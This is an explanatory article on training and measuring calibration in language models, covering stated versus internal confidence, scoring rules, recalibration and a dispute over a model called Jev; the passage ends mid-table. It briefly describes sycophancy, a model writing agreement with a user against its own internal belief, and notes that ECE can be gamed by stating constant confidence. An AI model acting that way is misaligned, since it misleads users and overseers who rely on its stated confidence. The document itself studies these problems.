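# Training language models for calibration and probabilistic reasoning: effects on reliability and safety

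## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of what they write is correct, but their false statements usually read as fluently as their correct ones. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore tried to train models to attach probabilities to their answers that match how often the answers are right. This match is called calibration. For example, about 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers also train models to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, to forecast real events, or to estimate how likely a claim is to be true instead of imitating the people who make it. All of this work requires some way to express how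 uncertain a model is, and the several that exist often give different numbers for the same answer.

### From probabilities to text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again. The model now gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program repeats these steps until the reply ends. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Real models work with tokens,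 which are words or pieces of words, but the procedure is the same.

A language model also answers questions by predicting what text comes next. If its training text held many lists of questions and answers, then after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a sign that an answer should follow, it gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". It doesn't look the answer up unless the developers have connected it to a search engine or another tool. At the level of text prediction, a model is uncertain when it spreads its probability over many continuations instead of concentrating it on one.

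### How developers train a model

The probabilities come from training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers called parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably reply to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the Llama base model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The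 model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer questions. Developers apply the same next-token penalty used in pretraining to example questions paired with good replies, usually counting only the reply's tokens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the next stage in the training process that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely. This stage rewards the replies that people prefer, which may not be correct.

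Where a program can check the answer, developers can replace the reward model with a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of the prime numbers below 20, and a reply that ends in 77 gets a 1. The training procedure samples several answers to each question, shifts the parameters towards the correct ones, and repeats this many times over the same questions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, were the first models successfully trained this way on a large scale. A plain correctness reward does not depend on confidence, so a wrong answer gets a 0 whether the model presents it as a guess or as a certainty.

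### Three readings of uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is token probability, the probability that the model internally assigns to the words of its answer. A long answer's probability is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, where a small gap indicates uncertainty.

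Researchers can measure answer consistency without access to the model's internals. They ask the same question many times, group the replies by meaning and count how often each answer comes up. Some also reword the question between runs to test whether the answer depends on the phrasing. This method takes ten or a hundred runs per question instead of one.

Stated confidence is the model's written estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, such as "80%". It is the easiest of the three measures to obtain and the only one an ordinary user sees. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so the number need not match the probabilities inside the model or how often the model repeats the answer when asked again. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that such expressions partly imitate how people write about certainty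 in the training text.

The readings of uncertainty can disagree widely when a model's answers vary between attempts but none of them expresses doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a bare date, so a user who asked only once would have had no warning that it might be wrong.

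Suppose that, for the same question, the model gives a probability of 0.15 to the reply "3 July", 0.10 to "July 3rd" and 0.05 to "the third of July", and spreads the remaining 0.70 over other dates. The token probability of "3 July" is 15%. If a researcher samples a hundred replies and groups them by meaning, about thirty will name that day, so answer consistency is 30%. If asked how sure it is, the model may well write "90%". All three figures describe the same wrong answer. If the model first writes a paragraph of reasoning that settles on 3 July, the token probability of "3 July" after that paragraph will be close to 1, even though a second run might have arrived at a date in June.

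*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of models trained on human feedback, found that the confidence stated by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude 2 was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Results for Meta's Llama-2 were mixed. The finding suggested that users could get a usable confidence estimate just by asking for it. However, the study estimated the models' probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, so it was closer to comparing stated confidence with a coarse measure of answer consistency.

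Later work makes the result look less general. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 settings, this change alone reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated. On average, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse than it did after the original prompt. An answer's token probability therefore depends on the prompt, and a claim that one measure is better than the other means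 little unless the prompt is specified.

Calibration also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and found that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a larger divergence between the two readings in five models, including Google's small Gemma-3-4B. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The later results do not refute the 2023 finding, since much of the evidence comes from small open models and the original finding concerned the large commercial models of its day. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language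 Models* (2026), a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, found that commercial models are also overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest.

### Bayes' rule

Calibration concerns the match between probabilities and outcomes over many cases. Bayes' rule concerns how a single probability should change when evidence arrives. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. The probability of H before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior:

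P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / ( P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H) )

Suppose a technician wonders whether a recent update caused a server to crash. Based on past experience, the technician sets the prior at 0.3. An error message appears in 80% of the crashes that updates cause and in 40% of all other crashes, and this time the message is in the log. The posterior is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), which is 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46.

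Of 100 crashes, 30 come from updates, and 24 of those show the message. The other 70 have other causes, and 28 of those show it. So 24 of the 52 crashes with the message come from updates. Seeing the message therefore raises the probability that an update caused the crash from 30% to about 46%, which is still less than half. The 80% figure is the probability of the message given an update-caused crash, which is easy to mistake for the probability of an update-caused crash given the message.

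A technician who ignored the log and said "30%" after every crash would be perfectly calibrated, because updates do cause 30% of crashes. One who applied Bayes' rule would say 46% when the message appears and 12.5% when it does not, which would also be perfectly calibrated but would give colleagues much more information. Researchers who want models to reason about evidence therefore also check whether a model's stated probabilities change according to Bayes' rule when the prompt adds a new fact.

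### Accuracy, calibration, truthfulness and honesty

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly is 90% accurate, regardless of the confidence it assigns to each answer.

A model can be perfectly calibrated at any level of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

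A model can be honest without being truthful, because honesty is saying what one believes and truthfulness is saying what is true. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2005 might, if asked today, name Pluto as the ninth planet. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, so the answer is not truthful, but it is honest because the model's training supports it.

A model can also give a true answer dishonestly. Suppose a user insists, correctly, that a bridge opened in 1932. The model puts most of its internal probability on 1930 but writes that the user is right. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with users sycophancy, and it does not show up in an accuracy score when the user is right.

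Honesty is the hardest of the four to test, because testing it means comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and researchers can't observe those beliefs directly. They have to choose a proxy, such as the probability that the model internally assigns to a statement being true. Calibration needs no proxy, since measuring it means comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. That comparison doesn't involve the model's beliefs, so good calibration does not establish honesty. The model that always states 70% might have internal signals that distinguish its solid answers from its guesses, yet not report them.

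### Missing knowledge and chance

A model can be uncertain because it lacks information, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, or because the outcome depends on chance and no further information would settle it, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Kalai's birthday is an example of epistemic uncertainty. The date is fixed and some people know it, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date from its training text cannot work it out from anything else there. The next toss of a fair coin is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty.

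Uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance can lead a model to give the same answer. Asked for the probability of heads, it should write "50%" for a coin it knows to be fair, and also for a coin that has either two heads or two tails if it has no idea which. Inspecting the coin would resolve the uncertainty only in the second case. Answer consistency doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds either because, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out, a model may know the answer and still give varied replies when the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally good. Grouping replies by meaning accounts for the different phrasings but not for the ambiguity.

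The boundary also depends on what one takes as given. Someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is only clear inside a particular model of the situation. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that the standard definitions contradict each other, using an example much like the trick coin above. The uncertainty about that coin is as large as it can be if missing knowledge means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but very small if it means how many hypotheses remain. The paper adds that conversation can make an irreducible uncertainty reducible. "When does the bank close?" has no single answer if the user has not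 named the branch, but a model that can ask which branch can remove the uncertainty with one question.

In practice, it is probably enough to distinguish kinds of uncertainty by what would help. A search or more training helps when the model lacks knowledge, asking the user to clarify helps when the question is ambiguous, and a probability that people can plan around helps when the outcome depends on real chance. A percentage alone does not show which of these applies.

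### What an overseer can do with a stated probability

Someone who oversees an AI system usually sees its text and actions but not its internal probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence tracks its correctness, a reviewer can focus on the answers it is least confident about. With the other, the reviewer has to check everything or accept that one answer in ten will be wrong. Calibration also matters when software acts on a model's output without human review, because the stated probability can determine whether the system goes ahead or stops to ask a person. A rule such as "refer everything below 80% to a human" protects people only if the 80% is honest and calibrated under the prompt in use, and Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt does not carry over to another.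 Overseers also can't simply look up how well a given model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures.

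## How calibration is measured

Measuring calibration requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 30 are right. The model is calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident by ten percentage points at 90%. The common measures summarise these results differently, and some leave out information that matters to people relying on the model.

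### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The example model has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one below it, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8.

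Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, counting each bin in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6|, which is 0.05.

Now suppose the model had given the same answers but stated 70% confidence every time. Since 70 of the 100 answers are right, its ECE would be 0, the best possible value. But its confidence would no longer help someone decide which answers to check first. With the original confidences, they could start with the answers at 60%, which are wrong twice as often as those at 90%.

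Other calibration measures have the same weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proved that under all the measures known at the time, a forecaster who replaces every probability with their average never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes. If the example model replaced 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.75, its ECE would stay at 0.05. Reporting the true probabilities can even make the score worse. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If each distinct probability gets its own bin, a forecaster who reports them exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3, because each bin holds a single event that either happens or does not. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE near zero. The paper constructs a measure whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The measure splits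 the predictions into two bins at a random cut-off, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all cut-offs.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The example model's total over 100 answers is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5, so its Brier score is 0.205. The model that always states 70% scores 0.21, which is slightly worse.

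The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. To see why, suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected cost is

E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

If a model states confidence q and has probability p of being right, the derivative of its expected Brier score with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is zero at q = p, which is a minimum because the second derivative is 2. Some plausible scores, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, lack this property. Under that score, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%. Scores that have the property are called proper, and because they remove this incentive to exaggerate, developers also use them as training rewards.

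In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that explain the numbers above. The first is the calibration error, computed with squared gaps instead of absolute ones, which is 0.005 for the example model. The second depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The third, the resolution, measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy, and is 0.01 here. It is subtracted from the sum of the other two, so the Brier score is 0.005 + 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.205. A model that always said 70% would have no calibration error, but it would also have no resolution.

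The Brier score alone does not show whether a model is badly calibrated or just unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Comparing Brier scores across tests can also mislead, because the part of the score that depends on accuracy changes. In an extreme case from *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE of any tested language in Chinese, at 41.94%, but its Chinese Brier score was the second best among the non-English languages. The paper attributes this contradiction to a collapse in the model's ability and advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is at or below chance.

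The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. It is also proper. The example model scores 0.609, almost the same as the constant model's 0.611. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases its Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its log score from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% confidence, the log penalty is infinite. This makes the log score sensitive to dangerous mistakes, but it also means that a single answer can dominate the average.

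### Measures of ranking

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 of them and ties in 1,000, so AUROC is 1,300 / 2,100, or 0.62. The constant model gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the example model had stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.62, even though both values would be far too high.

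A risk-coverage curve shows how often the model would be wrong if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The example model's risk is 20% at half coverage and 30% at full coverage. For the constant model, the expected risk is 30% at any coverage. Researchers often report the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better. AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, but like AUROC, it does not change if confidence is inflated but the order stays the same.

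### Pitfalls

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose a model gets 35 of 50 answers right at 60% confidence and 40 of 50 right at 90% confidence. In separate bins, each group is off by ten points, so the ECE is 0.10. In one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

Binning matters especially for stated confidence because language models use only a few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. ECE for the same GPT-5.2 answers to a set of exam questions was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Comparisons within a study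 seem to depend less on binning. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, the models were less well calibrated in other languages than in English with either 5 or 25 bins. ECE figures from studies that bin differently are much harder to compare.

Small samples push ECE upwards. If ten answers each have an 80% chance of being right, seven or nine may well be right instead of eight, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in such a bin is about 0.10 with ten answers and 0.01 with a thousand. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of ECE is also biased, and that the bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the sample size.

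Grading errors can distort any of these measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that random grading errors add noise to AUROC without favouring any confidence measure, but that errors correlated with the confidence measure make the results misleading. For example, longer answers have a lower total probability, and some automatic graders, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, also mark longer answers down. A confidence measure based on total probability then looks better than it is. In the paper's experiments, answer length alone was competitive as a confidence measure under several of these graders, but ranked last when other language models did the grading. Those model graders also agreed best with human judgments on 450 answers, although Santilli and colleagues warn against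 using the same model both to grade answers and to estimate confidence in them.

Long answers are also harder to assess because a single confidence score could refer to each claim or to the whole text. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) splits an answer into claims that can be checked separately, such as a person's place of birth, then gives each a confidence score and judges whether it is correct. The researcher still has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and a model can improve its average by adding trivial claims.

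Averages also hide rare but confident errors. If 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong at 99% confidence, they add at most about 0.01 to ECE, however much harm they do. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where such errors do serious harm. The maximum calibration error is 0.10 in the example. But the largest gap often comes from the bin with the fewest answers, so this measure is especially unreliable with small samples.

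### Calibration depends on the data: the dispute over Jev

A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of spam and 20% of other email. At a company where half of all email is spam, Bayes' rule gives a message with the phrase a 75% chance of being spam. At a company where a tenth of email is spam, the chance is 25%. A model that sees only the message must assign it the same probability at both companies, so it can't be calibrated for both. Changes over time can cause the same problem. In an example from Google PAIR, a research group that publishes guides to machine learning, a calibrated weather model becomes miscalibrated once it starts to rain less often.

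This point was central to a dispute in September 2026 about Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe. A customer supplies information and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder said that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities because of a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the method or the model's architecture, as *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company developing a similar model, notes.

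Nine days after the launch, the blogger Alex Molas replied in *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) that a model may be calibrated on TypeSafe's data but miscalibrated on a customer's, as the spam example illustrates. Molas also cited a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. A change in the data can't explain that error, because the prompt contained the true probability. Molas advised customers to treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, not as probabilities.

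Two tests support the argument about data, partly because they found errors in opposite directions. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a test by Verne, where Islam is a data engineer. Jev sorted messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1% and an ECE of 0.086. The 41% of answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0. A single such message makes the average log score over the categories infinite.

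Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested Jev at Texas State University on police descriptions of road crashes, using 2,416 human judgments as the reference. Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough, according to a passage that Islam quotes from the paper. Many of the crash circumstances are rare, so probabilities that aren't low enough make them look more common than they are. Rafe and Das also tested two general-purpose language models on the same records and found that only one was calibrated as delivered.

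These results contradict TypeSafe's general claim. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "calibrated", which Almeida's launch post explains as "higher confidence means higher accuracy." That describes discrimination, which Jev showed in both tests. But Molas's title is also too strong, because Jev can be calibrated for a particular use if the customer has some labelled examples from that use.

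### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training, using examples with known answers, and leaves the model unchanged. Temperature scaling fits a single number T, raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps the old confidence to the new one. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which is more flexible but usually takes more examples.

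In the running example, recalibration would change 0.9 to 0.8 and leave 0.6 alone. ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.200. AUROC would stay at 0.62 because the order of the answers would not change. The main limit of the method is that it corrects the confidence given to a group of answers without identifying which of them are wrong.

A few labelled examples can be enough to improve calibration. In Verne's test, a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels brought it only to 0.058, which suggests that a single temperature could not correct the remaining error. Temperature scaling also could not help with the 6.2% of messages where the right category had a probability of 0, since 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. On the crash reports, Platt scaling or isotonic regression cut the calibration error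 by a factor of 3.3. These corrections hold only while the data and the prompt stay similar to those in the labelled examples, so a customer whose messages change needs new labels.

### Scores based on decisions

Some researchers directly score the decisions people make based on a model's confidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the user sets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 0.85, so the model should answer only if p is above 0.85.

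*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, L, whereas a single threshold treats all errors as equally serious. It estimates L by having language models compare the consequences of mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 and an unnecessary refusal carries a penalty of C, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C) / (1 + L). With C = 2, this threshold is 50% when L is 5 and 86% when L is 20. Among 20 recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions that no model should have answered, compared with 62% for GPT, and had a higher overall utility, at 0.82 compared with 0.73. The main comparison used only the models' choices to answer or refuse, so it measured their judgment about when to answer more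 than the quality of their confidence figures.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages a model's score over every confidence threshold from 0 to 1. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t), and abstention earns 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%. The model answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns s and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so BAS is proper too.

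The table applies these measures to the running example.

| Measure | States 0.9 and 0.6 | Always states 0.7 | Recalibrated to 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.356 |

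BAS ranks the constant model just above the original one, while the Brier score ranks it below. Both scores are proper, but they weigh the original model's overconfidence differently against its ability to separate better answers from worse ones. Once recalibration removes the overconfidence, both scores rank the original model higher because its confidence carries information.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models and found cases where BAS detects a difference that the usual measures do not. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 100%. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and using the most likely one, raised its BAS to −0.25 with little change in accuracy.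 Isotonic regression cut its ECE to 1.5%, but BAS rose only to 0.02, about what a model would get by never answering. The recalibrated confidence figures were accurate, but few were high enough to justify using the answer. BAS tracked the log score closely across models and tasks, so its main advantage may be that its value has a direct meaning for someone deciding whether to accept an answer.

### The case for routine reporting

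Developers could already report most of these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in a 2026 position paper that tests with multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code already grade each answer, and that researchers can ask a model for its confidence on almost any task. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence like a failure to report basic training settings. They argue that poor calibration harms research as well as users, because researchers rely on models' confidence when they use one model to grade another or to select training data. Kalai and colleagues have proposed changing the main score to penalize a confident error more than "I don't know".

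A column containing only ECE would be easy to game with constant confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge. Reporting a proper score together with AUROC would reveal this. Even then, the figures would describe only the benchmark's questions, so a customer with different questions would still need to test the model on their own data. Open-ended writing, where many different replies can be good, has no agreed definition of confidence or correctness, and the paper leaves both to future research.

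## What ordinary training does to calibration

Developers rarely train a model for calibration, but every stage of training affects it. Pretraining tends to calibrate the model's token probabilities. The later stages, which reward replies that people like or answers that a program marks correct, usually make the model more accurate but less well calibrated.

### Pretraining

Suppose a model gives some next token a probability of 0.7 in many places, but the token comes next in only 60% of them. Counting only whether that token appears, the average log penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. If the model gave a probability of 0.6 instead, the penalty would fall to 0.673. In general, for a model probability q and a true frequency p, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p. Pretraining reduces this penalty, so it tends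 to remove such errors wherever the model is flexible enough to correct them.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives a version of this argument for whole texts. Suppose one multiplies all of a model's probabilities above some cut-off by the same factor, then rescales the whole distribution to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the rate at which the penalty changes with the factor equals the calibration gap at that cut-off. So if a gap remains, this simple adjustment would still lower the penalty.

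Early tests fitted this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token (A, B, C or D). Base models' probabilities for these tokens are often calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted calibration before and after the later stages of training, and it was worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe that report as an exception, since later releases did not continue to include such plots.

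Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured a model's confidence in an answer by sampling 50 replies and taking the share that gave the most common answer. The paper reports more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

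Their explanation extends the argument about the log penalty. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to replies that mean the same thing, and that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by making all of those replies less likely. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this change only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The paper proves that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement remains. It has only partial proofs that pretraining finds these improvements, so the researchers also tested the idea by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

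The theory also predicts that calibration should fail on long calculations, because a model usually can't predict the result in advance. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were indeed underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of them.

Even a perfectly calibrated base model makes plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that models that predict text well will hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The *Nature* paper extends the argument to training text that contains no errors and includes replies such as "I don't know". Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. The share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item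 will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. About 20% of birthday questions will therefore be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated base model states dates about as often as the training text does, so it will guess, and 364 of every 365 guesses will be wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, but rarely on capital cities, which the text mentions many times.

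A model that always wrote "I don't know" in such cases would avoid these errors but would be miscalibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, but their conclusion does not apply to stated confidence. A model that gives a date and says the date has less than a 1% chance of being right no longer imitates its training text, but its stated confidence is calibrated.

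### Training on human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log penalty as pretraining, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to damage calibration the way rewards can. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

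Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the combined effect of the later stages on six open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took each model's probabilities for the four answer letters as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, after later stages | ECE, base | ECE, after later stages |
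|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
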